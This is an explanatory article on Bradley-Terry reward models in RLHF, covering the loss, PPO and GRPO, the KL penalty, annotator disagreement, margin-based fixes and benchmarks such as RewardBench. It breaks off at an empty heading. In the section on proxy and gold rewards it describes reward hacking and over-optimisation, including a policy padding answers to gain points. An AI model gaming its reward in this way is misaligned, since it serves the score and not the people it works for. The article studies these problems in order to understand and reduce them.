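# Why Bradley-Terry reward models separate good responses poorly, and how this bears on reward hacking and plateaus in instruction following

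## What is a Bradley-Terry reward model, and how is it used in training?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure the response's quality. Chatbot developers use it in place of a human judge because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. The most common kind learns from comparisons. A judge, who may be a person or a language model, marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit the reward model to many such choices. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that links the choices to the scores in 1952.

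A common explanation of what goes wrong with this method is that Bradley-Terry reward models do not reliably separate responses of similar quality, training exploits the resulting errors (reward hacking), and progress on complex instruction-following benchmarks then stalls. These benchmarks give a model prompts that each contain several explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a topic to avoid. They measure how many requirements the responses meet, and often a response passes only if it meets all of them. Each of these problems could occur without causing the next. A reward model may confuse similar responses without much harm to training, and a plateau may have causes unrelated to rewards.

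### From taste tests to chatbots

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced interest in the method to sensory testing, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire quickly. Comparing two samples is easier than rating ten. The 1952 Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive "worth". The probability of choosing one item over another is its worth divided by their combined worth, so an item of worth 3 beats an item of worth 1 three times out of four. Ernst Zermelo proposed the same formula for chess in 1929. In one of Bradley and Terry's examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets and could not call a tie. The first diet won one of its ten comparisons with one taster and seven of ten with the other. When the results were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, totals that almost completely hid the tasters' sharp disagreement.

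In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the Bradley-Terry model into reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They wanted simulated robots to perform tasks whose reward is hard to write down, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, and the researchers fitted a reward to these choices. They let raters declare ties and assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

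*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) did the same for language models that summarise Reddit posts. Labellers preferred summaries from its smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions of every kind and introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is now one of several training stages, alongside training on tasks whose answers a program can check, but the Bradley-Terry version remains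 the most common reward model.

### The formula and the loss

Worth has to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can return any number. The usual fix is to write worth as e raised to the power of a score r. The share of combined worth then simplifies to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z is zero. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap. If the gap is d, the odds that a judge picks the higher-scored response are e^d to 1.

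To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, averaged over all the preference pairs in their data:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This amounts to looking for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable.

| Reward gap | Chance that a judge picks the higher-scored response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
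| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

At a gap of 0.1, the formula predicts close to a coin toss. The gap also affects how strongly the loss pushes the scores apart. The size of the loss's slope is 1 minus the probability given to the recorded choice, so it is 0.475 for a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.1 and only 0.018 for one with a gap of 4. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model scores almost equally or in the wrong order.

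A small gap between two scores can be correct. If 60 judges in 100 would pick response A over response B, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a reward model that returned a gap of 4 would be wrong. The gap measures how consistently judges would choose one response over the other, and only indirectly how much better that response is. Under the formula, two responses of nearly equal merit should get nearly equal scores. A small gap becomes a problem when small errors in the scores are as large as the gap.

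### A language model that returns one number

An ordinary language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and an output layer uses that list to score every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To make a reward model, developers take a language model, usually one already tuned to follow instructions, and replace the output layer with a small one that returns a single number. Stiennon and colleagues initialized this new layer randomly and trained it together with the rest of the network. In the standard design Lambert describes, the layer uses the hidden state at the last token, by which point the network has processed the prompt and the whole response.

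The reward model scores each response in a pair separately, and the two scores are compared only in the loss. The trained model can therefore score a single response on its own.

A response in a reward-model dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate N separate scores. The network therefore has to predict scores from features of the text that recur across pairs, and every score for a new response is an extrapolation. By contrast, Bradley's main worked example, a taste test, had 372 comparisons of four versions of a product, plenty to estimate a separate worth for each. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, drew the same contrast between reward modeling and public chatbot rankings, which also use the Bradley-Terry model and had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language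 models.

Sun and colleagues also stated the assumptions under which the formula fits human judgements. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives it with some personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. (If the distribution is normal instead, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which Bradley found to give very similar answers in practice.) They proved that, given these assumptions, enough data and a reasonably smooth reward, a neural network can recover the preference probabilities, and from them the reward up to an added constant.

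### Why scores do not carry over between prompts

The constant matters more than it may seem. Add any number c to both scores and it cancels:

σ((r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so the constant c added to their scores can differ between prompts without changing the loss. A poem that scores 3 may therefore be no better than an answer about taxes that scores 1, and it may be worse. The same weights produce the constants for all prompts, so they are not random, but the training data provides no check on them.

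Christiano and colleagues had the same problem with robots and games, and shifted the rewards to average zero because the comparisons left their overall level "underdetermined". Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A single shift sets the overall level but doesn't determine the constant for each prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts would fix these constants relative to one another, and Sun and colleagues found no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt.

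The loss determines the scale of the scores, because doubling every score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 0.731 to 0.881.

### One prompt from start to finish

In one post from the Reddit data, a 20-year-old is nervous about their first ever date, which is the next day. They plan to cycle to the beach with their date and want tips on what to bring and do. Stiennon and colleagues printed several summaries of the post. One mentions the beach and the request for advice but omits that this is a first date. Another includes the first date, the cycling and the nerves.

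The process starts with a policy, which is the language model being trained, viewed as a distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Here the starting policy has learned to imitate human summaries. The researchers sample summaries from it and from other sources and send them in pairs to labellers, who pick the one that better conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it. If a labeller picks the fuller summary, that summary and the rejected one form a preference pair. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses at once, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

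Suppose the reward model initially scores the chosen summary 0.3 and the other 0.5. The gap is −0.2, so the model assigns a 45% probability to the labeller's choice, and the loss is 0.80. A training step adjusts the weights to raise the first score and lower the second. Because the same weights score every summary, the step also raises the scores of summaries that resemble the chosen one, which may share its crucial detail or just its length. One comparison isn't enough to determine which feature mattered. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the effects of accidental features should mostly average out, provided that labellers' choices don't systematically favour them. Developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

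The simplest way to use the finished reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from the policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. All N summaries answer the same prompt, so the unknown constant is the same for each and does not affect which one is kept.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores the finished text, and the algorithm updates the policy to make the response's tokens more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. The difference between the actual and expected scores is called the advantage, and the two best-known algorithms estimate it differently.

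Stiennon and colleagues and InstructGPT's developers both used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with the prediction. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction since the response was sampled, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction.

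Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not use the second network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the prompt's constant. The division removes differences in how widely each group's scores are spread. Four summaries with scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 get the same advantages (−1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41) as four with scores of 0, 2, 2 and 4, so both groups push the policy equally strongly. But by the Bradley-Terry formula, judges would prefer the best summary to the worst about 55% of the time in the first group and 98% of the time in the second. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

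### The KL penalty

Left alone, either algorithm can carry the policy far from the text on which the reward model was trained. Most implementations of RLHF therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

training reward = r(response) − β × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy).

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to produce a summary as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3 points. Stiennon and colleagues used the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

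The strength of this restraint depends on β. If training ran until no further gain was possible, the odds of the policy producing A rather than B would equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. A gap of 1, at which the formula predicts that judges would disagree in more than a quarter of cases, multiplies them by about 22,000. Real training runs stop well short of that optimum, but they still push a mild preference towards near certainty, and do so just as strongly when the gap is a mistake. A larger β weakens this effect but also slows the real improvement. Lambert notes that many developers turn the penalty off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

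### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. The gold reward is the true quality that this score is meant to track. Researchers can't measure true quality directly, so experiments usually use a stronger judge in its place, such as a panel of people or a much larger reward model.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the example of video recommendations that promote click-bait. A video site wants to show people videos they will be glad to have watched (the gold reward) but counts clicks (the proxy). At first, clicks match satisfaction fairly well because people tend to click on what interests them. Then uploaders discover that a shocking title brings clicks whatever the video contains. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve what it was meant to measure. If it goes far enough, clicks keep rising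 while viewers grow less satisfied, which is called over-optimisation. Reward hacking can also occur without over-optimisation, as when a policy pads its answers to gain points but is still getting better on balance.

Lambert points out that over-optimisation also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy can score well on new prompts too, because the score itself is flawed. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with an early version of their reward model. Labellers judged that a little optimisation improved the summaries but a lot made them worse. With enough optimisation, the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preferences. In 2026, Lambert still considers the problem unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model.

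## What does a comparison leave out about how good a response is?

In standard Bradley-Terry training, the label on a preference pair records only which response the judge picked. When two labellers compare the same two summaries of a Reddit post, one may think the fuller summary is far better, while the other can hardly tell them apart and picks the fuller one because the form requires a choice. Both produce the same label, which omits the size of the difference, the possibility of a tie and the reason for the choice.

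Developers often collect data on how strongly annotators prefer one response to another, then don't use it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta's Llama 3 team asked annotators to choose among four strengths of preference, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the pairs in the bottom two.

Ties are common when judges can declare them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and 148 of the 821 judgments that the researchers kept were ties. Some developers deliberately leave the option out. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues made annotators choose so that they would look harder for small differences. Each response also had a separate helpfulness rating on a five-point scale, and when the two ratings in a pair were equal, annotators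 still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. A forced choice can therefore pick up real differences that ratings miss, but it can also produce noise. In 22% of the pairs, the annotators' choices averaged out to roughly zero, and the researchers dropped those pairs from training.

A comparison also leaves out why one response is better, and this is harder to restore. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studied generative reward models, which write a critique of both responses before naming the better one. With only two possible verdicts, such a model can easily be right by luck. Correct verdicts came with flawed critiques in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where "flawed" meant too unlike a human critique of the same pair. These figures may be somewhat high, because a sound point that the human didn't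 mention would count against the model. Rewarding two smaller models for matching the human critiques as well as the verdicts made them more accurate than rewarding the verdicts alone.

Written reasons don't always help, though. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one model to write the annotators' justifications before its verdict and another to give only the verdict. The model that wrote justifications scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better response in a pair. The verdict-only model scored 90.0. They cautioned that they had only about 6,600 examples and that the justifications had no fixed format.

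### How often do judges agree?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a group who supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, reports an average human agreement of 67.0%. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on which response is more helpful and 86% on which is less harmful.

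How often labellers agree depends heavily on how close the responses are. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement rates from about 65%, when their least proficient labellers compared two samples from one policy, to about 85%, when their most proficient labellers made the easiest comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already noted that there is often no clear right answer when outputs are similar, so even careful labellers who understand the task the same way disagree.

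People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, had ten participants repeat a total of 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, with 73.9% agreement where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The 58.6% is 17 out of 29, too few comparisons to rule out chance. The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 clearest preferences.

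Better instructions remove some of the noise. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) told annotators to count omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones, which raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 0.63 to 0.75. Language models used as judges agree with each other more often than people do, over 90% of the time in *TaP* (2025) compared with nearly 80% for humans. But judges can also agree because they share a bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model predicted users' clear preferences correctly 59.6% of the time, and automatic judges chose the personalised answers much more often than the users did.

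### How many labels does a close pair need?

Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 0.1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the better response wins 52.5% of comparisons, so a single label is wrong 47.5% of the time. The majority of three labels is still right only 53.7% of the time.

To see how many labels would settle the matter, note that with n independent labels, the observed share of wins varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. At the usual 95% level, a result differs from a coin toss if the share is at least 1.96 standard deviations away from one half. The number of labels at which a share of 52.5% just meets this test is therefore

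n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.025)² ≈ 1,500.

Even 1,500 labels is an optimistic estimate, because it gives the observed share only an even chance of reaching the threshold. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,100 labels. For small gaps, the number of labels needed for an even chance is roughly 15 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels.

| True reward gap | Better response wins | Two judges agree | Labels needed to tell the pair from a coin toss |
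|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 50.1% | about 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 53.0% | about 64 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.7% | about 18 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 79.0% | about 7 |

The agreement column assumes that judges choose independently with the same probabilities. If every pair were equally close, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.6. Real datasets mix clear wins with near-ties, and agreement on the near-ties is much lower than the average.

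Most pairs get a single label. HelpSteer2-Preference collected three to five for each pair, but its researchers used the extra labels mainly to remove doubtful pairs. They kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, then dropped the pair if those three were still far apart or averaged out to zero. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The remaining labels are more reliable, but they contain little evidence about close calls. Meta also filtered out pairs with similar responses, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

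This matters because close calls become more common as a policy improves. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches of comparisons, with responses generated by successively better models. Over that time, there was a sharp rise in the share of pairs where annotators rated one response "negligibly better" or were unsure which was better.

### How a network shares evidence between pairs

A reward model doesn't need 1,500 labels on each pair, because it uses the same weights to score every response. If listing the oven temperature makes a recipe 0.1 points better, one label on each of 1,500 pairs of recipes that differ in this way is about as informative as 1,500 labels on one pair. Unrelated differences between the recipes should average out. In a dataset of 80,000 pairs, about one pair in 50 would have to differ in this way.

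The pooling works when a difference recurs, the network can detect it, and the errors in the labels are unrelated to it. A wrong sign in a proof may meet none of these conditions. That particular mistake may occur only once, so the network has to learn to check proofs in general. A hurried annotator may also miss it and prefer the proof with the neater layout.

If many annotators make the same kind of error, collecting more labels doesn't correct it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who attend to only part of what matters and otherwise fall back on habits, such as preferring familiar formats or concise answers. If a habit is consistent, Bradley-Terry scores can fit the resulting choices perfectly, so a good fit doesn't reveal the habit. The scores rank the worse response first wherever the habit outweighs the difference in quality that annotators noticed. This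 is especially likely when two responses are close in quality, because there is little difference to outweigh.

Contradictory labels cause a different failure. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, found that models trained on a mix of pairs expressing opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Presumably the labels about substance partly cancelled out, leaving format as the most consistent signal.

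### Why the loss treats near-ties and clear wins alike

The missing size also affects each training step. Write d for the current reward gap, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, so that the loss is −log σ(d). The slope of the logistic function is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), and the chain rule gives

slope of the loss = −σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) / σ(d) = −(1 − σ(d)).

A training step therefore pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(d), where d is the current gap between them. Nothing else about the pair affects the strength. Suppose a near-tie and a clear win both have a gap of 0.2 at some point in training. Both get a push of 0.45, although the near-tie's gap should end up near zero and the clear win's perhaps near 4.

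Repeated labels would correct this. If judges prefer response A with probability p, and d is A's score minus B's, the average push over many labels is

p(1 − σ(d)) − (1 − p)σ(d) = p − σ(d).

Averaged over many labels of the same pair, the push on the reward gap is zero when the predicted probability equals the true one, and it reverses if the gap grows too wide. With only one label, the push shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero or reverses. A network flexible enough to tell this pair from all the others can therefore keep widening the gap for as long as training continues, even if the label was wrong. Training usually makes only one pass through the data, which limits how far the gap grows, and other pairs that share features with this one may push the gap the other way.

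*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, describes this weighting as "implicit hard-example mining". This helps if the pairs the model hasn't yet separated have reliable labels, but a near-tie with an almost random label also counts as a hard example.

Liu and colleagues found that small reward models trained without ties put most pairs in the right order but made many of the gaps between scores far too wide. They trained the models on 32,768 pairs, varying the proportion of ties, and measured average loss against the preference probabilities of a much larger reward model, which they took as the truth. With no ties in the training data, a model based on Llama had a loss of 1.04 and one based on Gemma 6.48, both worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving every response the same score. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Accuracy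 on pairs from the same source hardly changed, rising from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma.

### Small differences that decide everything

Training changes the scores by updating the network's weights. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the size of this update depends both on the push on the scores and on how differently the network represents the two responses internally.

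The reward model's final layer multiplies the hidden state h by a list of weights w and adds up the results. The gap is therefore w · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)), and the gradient of the loss with respect to w has size

(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖.

The last factor is the distance between the two hidden states. The formula is exact for these final weights. Xie and colleagues derived an upper bound of the same form for the rest of the network, assuming that the hidden states change smoothly with the weights.

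A step along this gradient widens a pair's gap in proportion to the square of the distance between its hidden states, because the step changes the final weights w in proportion to the distance, and the new w then acts on the same difference between hidden states. So if one pair is a tenth as far apart as another with the same gap, a step of the same learning rate changes w by a tenth as much and widens that pair's gap by a hundredth as much.

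Two programs can be identical except that one stops its loop a step too early. A user would find one useful and the other useless, but their hidden states may be almost the same. A refusal and a detailed answer to a dangerous question, by contrast, differ from the first word. Even when the reward model is equally wrong about both pairs, it learns much less from the programs. Xie and colleagues confirmed this pattern on RewardBench, where gradients grew with the distance between hidden states among pairs with similar reward gaps. The reasoning category, which includes correct and incorrect code, had both the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

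The proposed remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' hidden states, then multiplies it by a running average of that distance to keep the overall size of updates steady. In tests on two small base models and two datasets, NormBT raised accuracy on the reasoning category by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points over the plain loss, and the RewardBench average by 1.2 to 1.7. The gains varied on harder tests, with the overall score rising from 57.87 to 58.98 on RM-Bench, which targets subtle differences, and from 30.08 to 34.17 on RewardBench 2. For instruction following, the score on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions rose from 23.75 to 31.87, but the score on a similar test in another benchmark stayed at about 54.8.

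A small distance between two answers can reflect either a decisive difference or a trivial one. Answers that differ only in a synonym are close together, so NormBT strengthens the update from that pair too. Xie and colleagues argued that close pairs in well-curated datasets are often the meaningful hard cases. But if many close pairs in a dataset have near-random labels, the ordinary loss's weak updates might help by limiting how much the reward model learns from that noise.

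### Putting the size of the difference back

If annotators record how much better a response is, the loss can make use of it. The Llama 2 team subtracted a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

In the larger of two versions, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. A margin of 3 raises the push on a pair with a score gap of 2 from 0.12 to 0.73, so training keeps separating the clear wins. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with the smaller margin and 62.9% with the larger one. The larger margin improved accuracy on clear wins but slightly reduced it on near-ties. The margin also tended to split the scores into two clumps, which could be a problem for reinforcement learning algorithms that are sensitive to the distribution of rewards. Meta dropped the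 margin for Llama 3, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling".

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, which amounts to showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. The scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for both the plain loss and the margin. The advantage did not carry over when Xie and colleagues tried the scaled loss and the margin on another dataset with two base models. The average score was lower than with the plain loss in three of the four comparisons, perhaps because the strength labels were noisy.

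Both methods still widen every gap, so if a "slightly better" pair already has a gap of 4, neither will narrow it. Liu and colleagues' approach can, because it replaces the yes-or-no label with a fraction Z, the share of people who would prefer the first response. The push on the gap d becomes Z − σ(d). A tie has Z = 0.5, which pulls the gap towards zero. "Slightly better" might have Z = 0.75, which pulls the gap towards log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, whether it starts above or below that value. Liu and colleagues suggested telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree.

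They tested this with simulated judges, again using a large reward model as the truth. The Llama-based model's accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7% when trained on binary labels, 80.2% with three levels (including ties), 81.0% with five levels and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. Adding ties alone gave about two thirds of the improvement that exact probabilities gave, and about three quarters for the Gemma-based model. But the simulated judges were designed to be right on average. Human annotators may use "slightly better" for anything from a 55% to a 90% preference, and the method would then pull gaps towards the wrong values.

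Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoided having to choose the numbers. Their method divides the range of possible score gaps into bands, one for each strength label and a middle one for ties, and learns the boundaries together with the scores. When a pair is labelled "slightly better", training raises its gap if it is below that label's band and lowers it if it is above. They also had to penalise large boundaries. They proved that without a penalty, once every pair is in its correct band, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by a constant greater than 1 always lowers the loss, so training would keep scaling them up without limit.

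The method cut the number of wrongly ranked pairs on RewardBench from 433 to 282, compared with plain Bradley-Terry training on the same human comparisons. Among wrongly ranked pairs, the average score gap fell from 3.8 to 0.5, and the largest from about 20 to less than 2.5. The gaps may have shrunk partly because the penalty keeps all scores small, and GRPO's division step would cancel a mere change of scale. The researchers also trained for eight passes through the data, which gives the plain loss more time to widen gaps on noisy labels. The results were closer against methods that already use preference strength, including the margin and the multiplied loss. The best version of the new method had the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons across two benchmarks, three base models and two datasets.

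It did recover the size of differences better. On held-out pairs, it predicted the annotators' strength label to within one level 72.5% of the time. The best reward model trained with the older methods, with the bands fitted afterwards, did so 48.7% of the time. The older methods' scores evidently lacked much of the information about size, and rescaling could not recover it.

In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to infer margins without asking annotators for them. They gave larger margins to pairs whose responses have similar hidden states and whose scores the model has not yet separated. This is nearly the opposite of Llama 2's rule, which gave similar responses the smallest margins. With 40,000 training pairs, APLOT averaged 74.1 on RewardBench, against 64.5 for the plain loss and 66.1 for a fixed margin of 1. Most of the improvement came from safety questions, and the fixed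 margin did slightly better on reasoning. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels, APLOT still beat the plain loss, averaging 76.2 against 72.4 on three other tests. However, a margin based on similarity requires a wide score gap whether the responses differ by a fatal bug or a synonym, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the synonym should produce almost no gap.

In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made the margin large when the reward model, used as a text generator, assigns the chosen response a much higher probability than the rejected one, and small when the model is uncertain. They reported a 13% improvement over the plain loss in ranking role-play dialogues, but their method also expands its own training data. ChARM pushes hardest on pairs where the model already favours the chosen response, while APLOT pushes hardest on pairs the model has difficulty separating. Neither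 method gets new information from the judge about how much better the chosen response is, so their gains probably come more from how they distribute training effort than from recovering what the label left out.

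## How often do reward models pick the better of several close responses?

To test a reward model, researchers give it responses already ranked by quality and count how often it scores the better one higher. On one of the main benchmarks, the strongest reward models now pick the one right response out of four about 85% of the time. But a model near the top of that benchmark ranks two responses to a complex instruction correctly only about 57% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from how close the responses are in quality.

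### Why the first tests were easy

Before 2024, developers usually tested a reward model on preference pairs held back from its training data. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RewardBench* that accuracy on such pairs reaches at most 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree about so many of them. A mediocre reward model and a nearly perfect one could therefore both score 65%.

RewardBench avoids this problem by using pairs in which one response is clearly better. Its four main sections contain 2,985 pairs on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. One chat subset, for example, pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and another pairs responses rated 10 out of 10 with responses rated 1. Only 37 pairs compare responses rated 7 or 8 with responses rated 5 or 6. All of the top 20 open models scored above 80% on the chat section,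 and the overall leader, ArmoRM, scored 96.9%.

Other parts of RewardBench were harder. Some pairs contain the same program with and without a bug, and others contain a plain answer to the question and a polished answer to a slightly different one. On the harder chat section, ArmoRM scored 76.8% and half of the top 20 models scored below 60%, while random guessing would score 50%. Newer models score higher, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance on the benchmark as close to saturation.

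### One right response among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first RewardBench in two ways. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are real user queries that had not been published before, so developers could not have trained on them. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version.

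Some of that drop comes from having more wrong responses. If a reward model scores the right response above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the right response will outscore all three wrong ones only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The true drop should be smaller because real errors are not independent. A right response with too low a score tends to lose to several wrong ones at once. On *RMB*'s helpfulness questions, the reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) picked the best of two responses 80.0% of the time and the best of three 68.2% of the time. Independent errors would give 64% for the best of three.

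Scores on RewardBench 2 also vary widely between domains. The table compares three systems. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general chatbot acting as judge. The third system, from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses a general language model to apply a rubric written in advance for each prompt and to give an overall grade. It adds programmed checks where a prompt allows them.

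| Domain | What is wrong with the other responses | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | They answer a different question | 98.4 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| Safety | They help when they should refuse, or the reverse | 96.7 | 88.1 | 92.2 |
| Factuality | They contain factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Ties | They are wrong, but several others are right | 81.2 | 81.1 | 97.3 |
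| Math | They reach the wrong answer | 77.6 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Precise instruction following | They break an explicit constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

The Bradley-Terry model does best when the wrong responses differ from the right one throughout, as when they discuss another topic or comply with a dangerous request, and worse when a single detail makes a response wrong. In one math question, for example, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and the wrong responses all call it obtuse. This pattern fits Xie and colleagues' finding that reward models learn least from pairs with similar hidden states. Gemini can work through a calculation before it gives a verdict, which may explain its lead in math.

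Some of the wrong responses in the factuality domain come from models that Malik and colleagues told to insert subtle errors, and others contain errors that models made unprompted. Reward models were worse at detecting the unprompted errors. A policy's errors in training are also unprompted, so benchmarks with planted errors may overstate reward models' accuracy.

The best scores have risen little since Skywork-Reward-V2's 84.1 in 2025. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached 85.0 with a language model that chooses rubrics, checklists and tools for each prompt, and 86.0 when it was also given materials specific to each question. Both this system and Weng and colleagues' run on mid-sized open models, so a larger judge might do better. Still, Skywork-Reward-V2, a small Bradley-Terry model that reads each response once and returns a number, comes within two points of them.

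### Attractive style and subtle errors

RM-Bench, from 2024, tests whether a reward model prefers correct responses regardless of their style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, math and safety. In the chat section, the wrong responses are copies of good ones with factual errors added. Each response comes in three styles, from short plain text to a longer version with headings and lists. In the easy comparisons the right response has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones the wrong response does. When the benchmark came out, leading models averaged 46.6% on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

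Newer models do far better. Weng and colleagues list Skywork-Reward-V2 8B at 97.0% on the easy comparisons and 86.5% on the hard ones, and their own system at 94.6% and 87.1%. The easy and hard comparisons differ only in style, so style must still change which response the Skywork model scores higher in at least one case in ten.

Its overall score is 92.8%. Wang, He and colleagues list 64.7% for an earlier Skywork model that had the same Llama base and was also trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The main change between the two was a much larger and more carefully filtered training set. At least on this test, better data fixed most of the problem without a new loss function.

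### Choosing among one model's own responses

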